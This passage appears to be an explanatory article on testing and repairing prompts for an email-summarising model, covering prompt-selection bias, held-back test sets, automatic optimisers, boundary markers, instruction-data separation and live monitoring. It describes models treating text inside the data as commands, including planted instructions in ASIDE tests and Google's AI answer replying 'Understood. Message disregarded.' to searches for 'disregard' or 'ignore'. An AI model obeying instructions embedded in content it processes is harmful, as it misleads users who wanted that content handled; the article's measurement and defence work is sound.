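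Hua and colleagues are probably right that average accuracy on ordinary questions varies much less in recent models than the older figures suggest. But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Their human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark and found that the answers to only 73 per cent of them were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 wordings. On a set of hard science questions, the figure was 52 per cent.

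In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased factual questions and maths problems and put them to 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family. They used settings that remove random variation between runs, and two automatic checks that each paraphrase was equivalent to the original. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points. But on up to 23 per cent of questions, the mark (right or wrong) for a model's answer to the original wording differed from its most common mark across all the wordings.

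For one small Qwen3 model, accuracy on a set of factual questions was exactly the same by both counts, although the verdict changed on 23 per cent of them. Equal numbers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For GPT-4.1, the verdict changed on only 9 per cent of the same questions and 3 per cent of one set of maths problems. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent, but none was completely consistent.

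Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before each question without changing the question itself. For example, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Across 16 models, answers that stayed the same were more likely to be right. On arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen right answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent when the researchers just repeated the question. On statistics questions, the figure was 60 per cent, little better than chance. In a wider set of 26 models tested on those statistics questions, newer models tended to be more consistent.

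Both 2026 experiments changed the part of the prompt that corresponds to the supplier's input text. The supplier can keep its instruction fixed, but it can't stop two customers from phrasing the same complaint differently. A random sample of real messages already contains this variety, so the supplier doesn't need to paraphrase them to estimate the failure rate.

The dispute is also mostly about whether answers are correct, and the questions in these tests rarely contain anything that could lead the model to do a different task. When the input does, wording can matter a great deal, even when a judge model scores the answers. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, moving the instruction below a request for code made the larger Llama model fail nearly every time. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey, concludes that later models depend less on carefully written examples but may still be affected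 by phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

### Choosing the winner on five messages

Suppose an employee writes 20 prompts, each of which produces a good summary for 70 per cent of the supplier's messages. None of them is good enough to use. The employee tries all 20 on the same five messages and keeps the one with the best score. Any one prompt gets five out of five with probability $0.7^5$, or 16.8 per cent. If all the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one prompt does so is

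$$1-(1-0.7^5)^{20} = 0.975.$$

On average, three of the 20 will have a perfect score. The employee can truthfully report five successes out of five for a prompt that fails on nearly one message in three.

The outcomes won't be independent, because a message that one prompt fails on will tend to make the others fail too. The table shows the same calculation under three assumptions, with every prompt still succeeding on 70 per cent of messages overall in each case.

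| How the prompts' failures are related | Chance that at least one scores five out of five |
|---|---|
| Independent | 97.5% |
| 60% of messages are easy (each prompt succeeds 90% of the time) and 40% are hard (40% of the time) | 83% |
| All the prompts fail on exactly the same messages | 17% |

Dependence makes a lucky winner less likely, but it doesn't make five messages more informative. In the last row, if one prompt scores five out of five, so do the other 19. The employee would then see 100 good summaries, but they would give no more evidence about the failure rate than five from one prompt. Twenty light rewordings of the same instruction are probably closer to this case than to independence.

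*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, finds that this bias is largest when samples are small and the options are nearly tied, and small when one option is clearly better. Choosing among twenty similar prompts by testing them on five messages is therefore close to the worst case.

People more often revise one prompt repeatedly than write 20 at once, but the same thing happens. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a harmful change measured with random error as large as the harm. Suppose a new sentence in the prompt lowers the success rate by 3 points and the test has a standard error of 3 points. The employee will see an apparent improvement about one time in six, and in those cases it will average 1.6 points. Anyone who keeps every change that appears to help will therefore gradually accumulate harmful ones.

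### Labelled examples that nobody counted

Researchers have made the same mistake. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) points out that studies claiming a model could learn a task from a few examples had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt, and had left those out of the count.

One study tested how well someone could choose a prompt with only five labelled examples. It used nine GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. One of the two selection methods it tried was cross-validation, which uses each example in turn as the question, with the other four in the prompt, and then picks the wording with which the model best predicts the answers.

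The selected prompts closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a random guess. For most of the smaller models, the prompt it chose beat the average one only about 56 per cent of the time. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help. The gap may be somewhat overstated, because the "best" prompt seems to be the one that scored highest on the test examples, probably partly by luck.

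Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered and counting every labelled example that influenced any decision. In the supplier's case, anyone reporting "five out of five" should add that the prompt was the best of 20 and was chosen on these same five messages.

### Holding messages back

The remedy is to divide the logged messages into a development set and a test set before anyone starts tuning. The employee can use the development set as often as necessary to compare prompts, read failures and change the wording. Nobody looks at the test set until the prompt is final. This separation is useful even when nobody is training the model because, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, it keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate.

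A fresh test set quickly exposes a prompt that did well by luck. A prompt that succeeds on 70 per cent of messages has about one chance in 44,000 of summarising 30 new random messages without a failure. The number of prompts the employee rejected earlier doesn't change that chance, because none of them ran on those 30 messages.

Messages from the same email thread should all go into one set. Otherwise the employee may tune the prompt on one half of a conversation and test it on the other, which would make the prompt seem to work better on new messages than it does. Nearly identical orders that a customer sends every week should also go into one set.

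Keeping test messages separate from tuning protects the result only until someone uses that result to make another choice. Suppose the supplier accepts a prompt only if it handles 29 test messages without a failure, as evidence that its failure rate is below 10 per cent. A prompt that fails on exactly 10 per cent of messages has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing. If the supplier tests up to ten such prompts, stopping when one passes, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that one will pass rises to 38 per cent.

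Reading the test failures makes the problem worse, because an employee who sees that message 17 failed can add a sentence to the prompt to handle it. The test set has then become part of the development set, and the next score will rise even if the prompt is no better on tomorrow's messages.

The simplest solution for the supplier is to draw new messages for each final test, since more arrive every day. It can also decide in advance how many attempts to allow and make each test stricter. With new messages each time, requiring 51 successes in a row instead of 29 keeps the total risk below 5 per cent over ten attempts. Where new cases are scarce, statisticians have proposed a "reusable holdout", which is designed to keep results valid when people use the same test set repeatedly.

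### What happens with automatic optimisers

Some programs now tune prompts automatically. One of them, GEPA, gives a language model the records of earlier attempts, including the mistakes, and has it rewrite the prompt. GEPA then scores promising rewrites on a validation set and returns the one with the highest score. This is much faster than tuning by hand, but it also produces many candidates to choose from.

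Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA and a similar program, SkillOpt, which edits a separate document of instructions. They estimated how much improvement luck alone could produce. If $k$ candidates are no better than the original, $n$ is the number of cases used to choose among them, and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two prompts' scores on the same case, the best candidate will appear to improve by roughly

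$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

The table shows their results in percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model. The reading questions required the model to combine facts from several passages.

| Program and task | Candidates | Cases used to choose | Gain luck could produce | Gain on those cases | Gain on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, reading | 9 | 100 | 3.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
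| SkillOpt, reading | 20 | 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, maths | 20 | 50 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, maths | 3 | 100 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last gain was larger than the formula's estimate, and only that one clearly carried over to new cases. The formula is a rough guide because it treats the candidates as independent and tends to overestimate. Even a gain above the estimate can fail to carry over. With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the reading score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the cases used to choose among candidates, but lowered it by 3.2 points on new ones.

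Some optimised prompts do improve results on unfamiliar inputs. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to tune the prompt of a GPT-5.4 system that researches questions and writes reports with citations. They used 24 tasks for training and 24 for validation, then tested the chosen prompt on 500 tasks about topics that appeared in neither set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks and from 0.702 to 0.781 on the new ones. The gain on the new tasks was less than half the gain on the validation tasks, and the new prompt did worse than the old one on 147 of the 500.

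The optimiser had copied answers from the training tasks into the prompt, and they made up nearly half of the text. But these answers did not raise the score even on the questions they came from, so Lumer and colleagues instead attribute the gap to choosing a prompt using a small sample and a noisy judge model. That seems plausible with only 24 validation tasks and seven candidates.

Held-back cases from the same source can miss some failures. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that continue to do well on such cases but get worse on harder or slightly different tasks, often after accumulating narrow rules. *AdaGEPA* (2026) proposes a modified version of GEPA. In tests on customer dialogues, its prompts beat standard GEPA's by 7.7 points on new dialogues about services it had seen during tuning and by 5.2 points on services it hadn't. For the supplier, the equivalent test would use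 messages from new customers or from a mailbox not used in tuning.

### When a fixed prompt needs tests of other wordings

A supplier that will use one fixed prompt doesn't need to show that other wordings work. Its failure rate depends on the exact text its software sends, and it can measure that rate directly with a fresh random sample. Sclar and colleagues accept that people building a larger system can reasonably choose a single layout that works well enough. The supplier would learn little about its own summaries from an average over 200 wordings it will never use.

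The prompt has to be fixed in every detail, including line breaks and the order of any examples. If the software picks different in-context examples for each message, it should do so in the test as well. If staff can type their own instructions, the supplier should collect a sample of what they type and test those wordings too.

Testing other wordings also matters when the supplier compares models. Sclar and colleagues found that when one of two Llama 2 models led by at least 2 points with one layout, the other led by at least 2 points with another layout about 14 per cent of the time. A prompt written for one model may also not suit another, so it is fairer to tune a prompt for each model on the development set and then run both models on the same held-back messages.

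A few small rewordings can also show whether a prompt is fragile. The employee could add a line break before the message, or change "text" to "message", and rerun the prompt on some long emails that end in a question. If these changes turn summaries into answers, small differences between customers' emails may do the same. The employee should run these tests on the development set and leave the results out of the estimated failure rate.

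## Repairing a prompt, rechecking it and watching it in use

Suppose the supplier's test shows that, with this prompt, the model summarises orders well but replies to most long complaints that end in a question instead of summarising them. The repair that takes the least work is to reword the instruction, and the one that takes the most is to train the model further.

Before changing the prompt, the employee should run the failing messages through it several more times, because some will have failed by chance. A message that fails on one run in five has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding on the next run even without a repair, and the employee might credit that success to a newly added sentence.

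### A clearer instruction

The supplier's instruction is to summarize "the following text". The supplier could add that the text is a message from someone outside the firm, and that the summary should report any question or request without answering it.

There is good evidence that stating requirements helps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and compared how often models met each one when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. Accuracy was on average 22.6 per cent lower for unstated requirements. Models met an unstated requirement almost every time in 41.1 per cent of cases, but in only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. The supplier's rule for blank emails is of this kind, so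 the prompt should state it.

Adding a sentence for every failure eventually makes a prompt worse. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the figure fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then used a program to search for the best set of requirements, which raised the Llama model's accuracy by 3.8 per cent on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but deleting a sentence is still a repair worth testing.

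Warning the model not to answer questions in the passage has worked less well. In DIM-Bench, the larger Llama model was given such a warning and still failed on 87 per cent of the passages that contained questions. Rewording the prompt is worth trying first because it takes almost no effort, but it may well not be enough.

### Boundary markers

The supplier's software has the exact start and end of each message, but the model must infer them. A small change to the software would add boundary markers. The best evidence on recent models comes from SEAM, a benchmark Panthi and colleagues built to test whether models can distinguish pasted text from a remark typed after it.

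Each of SEAM's 300 cases contains an editing request, the text to edit and, in most versions, a short remark from the user. The texts, 50 from each of six public datasets, include code, single sentences, longer articles, scientific passages and technical questions. The remarks, such as "I barely slept last night," contain no request, and a person would see at once that they don't belong in the text. The model should return the edited text without the remark. Panthi and colleagues use the term "absorption" for cases where the remark's meaning appears in the edited text.

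They ran every case in six versions:

- no remark;
- the remark on the line after the text;
- the remark after an additional blank line;
- markers around the text, with the remark outside them;
- the same markers, plus an instruction to leave out anything outside them;
- no markers, with a different remark that suits the text, such as a programmer's comment after a piece of code.

A scoring program searched each output for the remark's distinctive phrase, then for the same words in another order. For prose, it then used a small language model to look for a sentence with the same meaning. It counted a match only if the output for the version without a remark had no such match, which excluded text the tested model would have written anyway. The program did not penalize a model for mentioning the remark separately, for instance in a note saying it had left the remark out.

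All 20 models absorbed some remarks. DeepSeek V4 Flash added "Oat milk lattes are overrated, honestly" to the end of a sentence about vaccines. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked the remark about sleep into a technical question, which now began "After a sleepless night". The table shows the absorption rates (%) for six of the models.

| Model | Line break | Blank line | Markers | Markers and instruction | Line break, remark that suits the text |
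|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 41.3 | 47.3 | 28.0 | 12.0 | 53.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 25.0 |

The blank line did not significantly reduce absorption in any model, and it significantly increased absorption in three. Markers significantly reduced it in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. With the added instruction, the program detected no absorption in ten of the models.

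Because each model saw the same 300 cases with and without markers, Panthi and colleagues could compare the results case by case. These are the counts for Claude Opus 4.8:

| | Absorbed with markers | Not absorbed with markers |
|---|---|---|
| **Absorbed without markers** | 3 | 54 |
| **Not absorbed without markers** | 3 | 240 |

The 243 cases with the same result both times give no information about which version is better. That leaves 57 cases. If markers made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 3 would be

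$$2 \times \frac{1}{2^{57}}\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{57}{k} \approx 4 \times 10^{-13}.$$

The split was 61 to 0 for GPT-5.6-sol and 80 to 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison is more sensitive than one between two separate samples because case difficulty is the same on both sides. It also shows the three cases in which Opus absorbed the remark only with markers, which would not be visible in the overall rates.

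### What the added instruction cost

The repair was incomplete despite the zeros in the fifth column. Panthi and colleagues also checked whether the Python code that Opus returned in 50 of the cases was still valid. All 50 outputs were valid with no remark or with markers alone, but 16 were invalid with markers and the instruction. Eight of those became valid once the researchers removed lines in which the model had copied the markers into the code.

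The instruction fixed the failure that the benchmark measures but caused another that it doesn't measure. SEAM has no version with the instruction but without markers, so its results don't show how much the instruction would help on its own.

The results have other limits. The researchers constructed the messages. They found thousands of real conversations of a similar shape but didn't measure how models handle them. They used only 24 casual remarks, though dropping any one of them changed a model's line-break rate by at most 3.7 points, so no single remark explains the results. The scoring program may have missed some paraphrases. Newer models have come out since the tests.

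Absorption also depended heavily on how well the remark suited the text. Opus absorbed none of the casual remarks placed after code, but 81 per cent of those written as programmers' comments. Panthi and colleagues did not test markers with these better-disguised remarks.

The supplier's main uncertainty is whether markers also help with a different failure. A model that treats a remark as part of the input text has misjudged where that text ends, but a model that answers a complaint may know where the complaint ends and answer it anyway. The prompts in DIM-Bench labelled the instruction and the input, and the models still answered most of the passages that contained questions. So markers should help most when the supplier's instruction or a forwarded note could be mistaken for part of the message. They take little effort to add, so the supplier should add them and measure the result.

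The markers need wording that no message will contain. A customer's email could include the words "End of message", so SEAM's markers included a short code that did not appear in the text. Some products now mark pasted text automatically. Panthi and colleagues report that the chat box of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, does this in one code editor for pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. That rule would leave 100 of SEAM's 300 texts unmarked, including all 50 short sentences, which the models handled worst.

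### Examples of the failing type

If markers and a clearer instruction don't fix how the model handles complaints, the supplier can add an example complaint and its summary to the prompt. The complaint should end in a question, and the summary should report the question without answering it. Another example order could not show this.

The evidence for this repair is encouraging but indirect. In tests by Si and colleagues, added examples made the instruction-tuned model more likely to follow a less obvious rule. Later models given four examples almost never answered short questions instead of translating them, but a single example made some older models worse at translating. There seems to be no published test of this repair on summaries of messages that end in questions.

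The solved complaint should come from the development set. It makes every later request longer, and so slightly more expensive.

### Screening and rerouting

Some messages don't need to reach the model. The supplier's software can handle blank emails itself, send long threads to a person, and strip out earlier messages quoted in a reply.

Google has used this approach too, for the AI-written answers at the top of its search results. In *AI Overviews*, a post about earlier faults in those answers, it reported that it had built better ways to detect nonsensical queries that should not get one. It had also restricted the feature for queries where it was proving less helpful. The post is evidence that Google chose this repair, but not that the repair worked well.

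The supplier can estimate the benefit of a screen from its own figures. In the invented post, the prompt failed on 8.5 per cent of all messages. Five per cent of messages were unfinished or ended in a question, and the prompt failed on 71 per cent of those. Suppose a screen sends 80 per cent of these messages to a person, along with 2 per cent of the others by mistake. The person would then handle about six messages in every hundred, and the failure rate on the rest would be 5.9 per cent. Most of the remaining failures would come from threads, so the next repair should address those.

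### Another model

A newer or larger model may do better, but the supplier can't assume so. In SEAM, absorption did not consistently fall as models became larger or more capable. DeepSeek V4 Pro absorbed fewer remarks than the lighter V4 Flash, but with a plain line break, the old and small Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of all the models.

With markers, Llama-3.1-8B fell behind both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who compared the models before adding markers would have picked the wrong one for the repaired prompt. It makes more sense to try the easy repairs on each candidate model before comparing them. Panthi and colleagues caution that they could not use identical settings for every model, so small differences in the rates may not come from the models.

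Changing the model also means repeating the whole test, which usually costs more than the difference in price between two models.

### Further training

Training is the most expensive repair because someone has to collect examples, pay for the training and test a model that may have changed in other ways. Training helped in DistractionIF, but many failures remained.

Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *LLMON*, combined training with a kind of boundary marker. LLMON is an IBM notation for labelling each part of a prompt as an instruction or as data and specifying which instruction to carry out. The researchers trained two base models with about 3 billion parameters on instructions and responses in this notation, then tested them on 100 prompts that contained several instructions, only one of which the model should follow. These models succeeded 83 to 88 per cent of the time. Models trained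 on similar material in an ordinary chat format scored 0.0 and 0.4 per cent.

The gap overstates the benefit, because the ordinary training had not taught those models what the notation meant. One model's score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, fell from 61.5 per cent before training to 43.4 per cent after the full amount of training with LLMON. With ordinary training instead, it fell to 40.0 per cent, so the notation probably didn't cause the drop. On a test of following instructions, the models trained with LLMON scored 2 to 4 points lower than those given ordinary training.

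Hind and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. Their software used the labels to hide the unselected instructions from the model while it wrote its response. This raised the scores of three instruction-tuned models from 41–43 per cent to 69–72 per cent. The supplier couldn't hide a customer's question this way, because the model has to read the question to report it.

### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

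None of these repairs guarantees that a model will treat a message only as material to work on. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no such guarantee is possible in models of the usual design. They write mainly about security, but parts of their argument also apply to harmless text.

A model starts by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "write" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the supplier's instruction or from a customer's email. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from an instruction or from data, with both equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

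$$P_e = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 - TV\big),$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. At 0.9, for example, the observer would still be wrong 5 per cent of the time. For single words the overlap is obvious. Pant and colleagues found that 62 to 82 per cent of the tokens in a collection of instructions also appeared in a collection of users' messages, depending on how the model splits text into tokens.

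This step doesn't establish what happens once the model has processed a whole prompt, because context gives the model more information. For that case, the argument assumes that the internal representations of instructions and data still overlap. Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B suggested that the two were partly separate in every layer examined, and most separate in an early-to-middle layer. The paper presents this as support for the assumption, but its measure of separation is not the $TV$ in the formula.

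The next step in the argument is that training covers only a finite number of ways to phrase a text, while the possible ways are practically unlimited. Good behaviour on the phrasings in training therefore can't guarantee good behaviour on others.

The conclusion holds only for models that process instructions and data together, with no permanent label separating them, and make their decisions within that shared process. It formally concerns decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, not whether to summarise an email or answer it. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't give a failure rate, so it is consistent with a prompt that fails on one message in a million and with one that fails on half.

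The argument exempts designs that keep the two kinds of text apart, for example by processing them separately or leaving certain decisions to other software. Pant and colleagues name one existing method as an early example. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens. Their method takes the numbers in a data token's embedding two at a time and turns each pair through a right angle:

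$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a).$$

The model then receives a different input for the word "write" in an email than for the same word in an instruction, and nothing a customer types can change that. The method adds no parameters, but the model has to learn what the difference means. Zverev and colleagues trained several models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and responses.

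The test compared models with modified embeddings to the same models with ordinary embeddings. It used 9,160 prompts with an extra, unrelated instruction placed either among the instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the extra instruction among the instructions but not in the data. The modified models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher, even though the ordinary versions had boundary markers and a prompt that explained which part was which. The modified models remained about as useful on general requests, apart from one mixed result.

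ASIDE makes it easy for a model to recognise data, but in other tests ASIDE models still followed some of the instructions planted in the data, though fewer than ordinary models did. Pant and colleagues point out that recognising where a text came from doesn't stop it from influencing the output. This makes it doubtful that ASIDE provides the full separation they call for.

ASIDE requires data to be labeled in advance. That would be easy for the supplier, since every email is data. But ASIDE also requires changing and training the model, which customers of a commercial model generally can't do. For now, the supplier has to measure how well the model separates instructions from data.

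### Testing the repaired prompt

Success on the messages that led to the repair is weak evidence that it works, so the next step is to test the repaired prompt on new messages of the same type. If the original prompt failed on 71 per cent of complaints that end in a question, ten good summaries in a row of new complaints like these are strong evidence of an improvement, but they are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

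The employee also has to check messages that the old prompt handled well, because a repair that helps with a rare type of message can cause failures on a common one. Suppose the new wording fixes the failures on all unfinished or question-ending messages in the invented post, which removes 3.6 failures per hundred messages. If it also causes failures on 2 per cent of the finished reports, that adds back 1.6 failures per hundred messages, nearly half the gain. A small test can easily miss this damage. A test of 50 finished reports has a 36 per cent chance of showing none of the new failures, and it takes about 150 reports to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.

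The case-by-case method from SEAM also works here. The employee runs both prompts on the same 200 messages from the development set and finds, say, that the new one fixes 12 and breaks 3. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the repair probably helps overall. The three broken messages are still worth reading closely, because they might all be contracts, in which case the repair has created a new suspect type.

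Once the wording is final, the supplier needs a fresh random sample to estimate the new failure rate.

### When the model changes

A prompt can perform worse after a model update even if nobody edits the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o released in 2024 and three generations of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, using the same prompts and requirements. After an update, accuracy on a requirement fell in 22.9 per cent of cases and stayed the same or improved in the rest.

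Accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of the requirements that the prompt didn't state, nearly twice the rate for those it did. For example, the August version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. This is probably because newer versions follow stated instructions better but behave differently from older ones where the prompt leaves them a choice.

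These models are old, and the study used three tasks with requirements the researchers chose. But the supplier's prompt also depends on unstated requirements. It doesn't include instructions to write in English or leave out a greeting, and the current model may do both by default. Yang and colleagues recommend testing all known requirements whenever the model or prompt changes, including those the prompt leaves out. The supplier could keep about 150 scored messages for these tests, including some of each suspect type.

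It also has to know when the model has changed. Some providers offer dated versions that stay the same, along with a general name that can later point to a newer version. In SEAM, about five weeks after the main run, Panthi and colleagues tested most of the models on the remarks that suited the text. For six of the 20, they could not confirm that the version was the same. Storing the exact version name with every summary would avoid this problem.

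### Failures in products already in use

On 22 May 2026, people who searched Google for "disregard" found that the AI-written answer treated the word as a command. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google [Updated]* (2026) quotes the answer as "Understood. Message disregarded." The dictionary definition was below a large blank space.

This is a clear case of wrong-task output, because the person wanted information about a word and the model treated the word as an instruction. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reports the same problem with "remember", "start", "finished", "ignore" and "forget". Adding "definition" to the search didn't seem to help, though most other words still produced definitions. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* adds "stop" to the list. Google said that the feature was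 misinterpreting "some action-related queries" and that a fix would come soon. It told MacRumors that the fault was unrelated to the Search changes it had announced that week.

Google Translate had a similar problem a few months earlier. Google had announced that Translate would use its Gemini models to handle idioms and slang better. In February 2026, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the new Advanced mode sometimes followed instructions in the text instead of translating them. Users also noticed that it could treat a question they wanted translated as a request to the model, according to Ubergizmo (2026). Researchers had already measured the same failure in translation tests. The reports don't show how often it happened in Google Translate.

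Apple's news summaries failed in a different way. In December 2024, the BBC complained that an iPhone feature had combined several of its news alerts into a notification that falsely said a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, then restored them later that year in iOS 26 with a warning that summarising could change a headline's meaning. The feature had produced a summary, as intended, but the summary was false. Boundary markers would not be an obvious repair for that, and a check for answers or commands in the output would not have caught the error.

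### Watching live outputs

Testing before launch can't cover messages that nobody has sent yet. The simplest way to watch a system in use is to read a random sample of its outputs alongside the original messages. Suppose an employee reads 20 summaries a week and investigates if two or more perform the wrong task. If the rate of wrong-task outputs rises from 3 to 10 per cent, the employee has a 61 per cent chance of noticing in the first week and an 85 per cent chance within two. If the rate stays at 3 per cent, about one week in eight will produce a false alarm.

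An automatic check can cover every message. With 400 messages a week, the judge model that catches 70 per cent of wrong-task outputs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others would flag about 16 outputs at the usual rate and 35 at the higher one. An alarm set at 28 flags would go off in about nine weeks out of ten at the higher rate and in fewer than one in a hundred at the usual one. The supplier can set similar alarms on the messages themselves, since a sudden rise in blank emails or long threads means the earlier failure rate no longer applies.

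The automatic alarm is more sensitive, but it detects only the failures someone designed it to detect. A judge that checks whether a summary answers a question might pass one in the wrong language. The random sample can reveal failures nobody expected, and it shows whether the judge is still accurate. Readers can help by reporting bad summaries, but they are unlikely to report a misleading one that looks right.

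The supplier also needs a fallback for summaries that fail a check. The software could show the first two lines of the original message instead. At the usual rate, this would replace nearly as many good summaries as bad ones, but it is probably worthwhile because the reader still has the message.

For a wider failure, the system should fall back on an older method that still works. Google Translate users could avoid the unwanted replies by switching back to Classic mode. In the search incident, techyes (2026) carried a report that Google had stopped showing AI-written answers for "disregard" by that Friday, though "ignore" and "skip" had still produced broken ones that afternoon. If the supplier blocks one input at a time, others will keep failing until someone finds them. It should therefore be able to turn off all its summaries at once, and decide in advance who may do so and how many failures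 would justify it.
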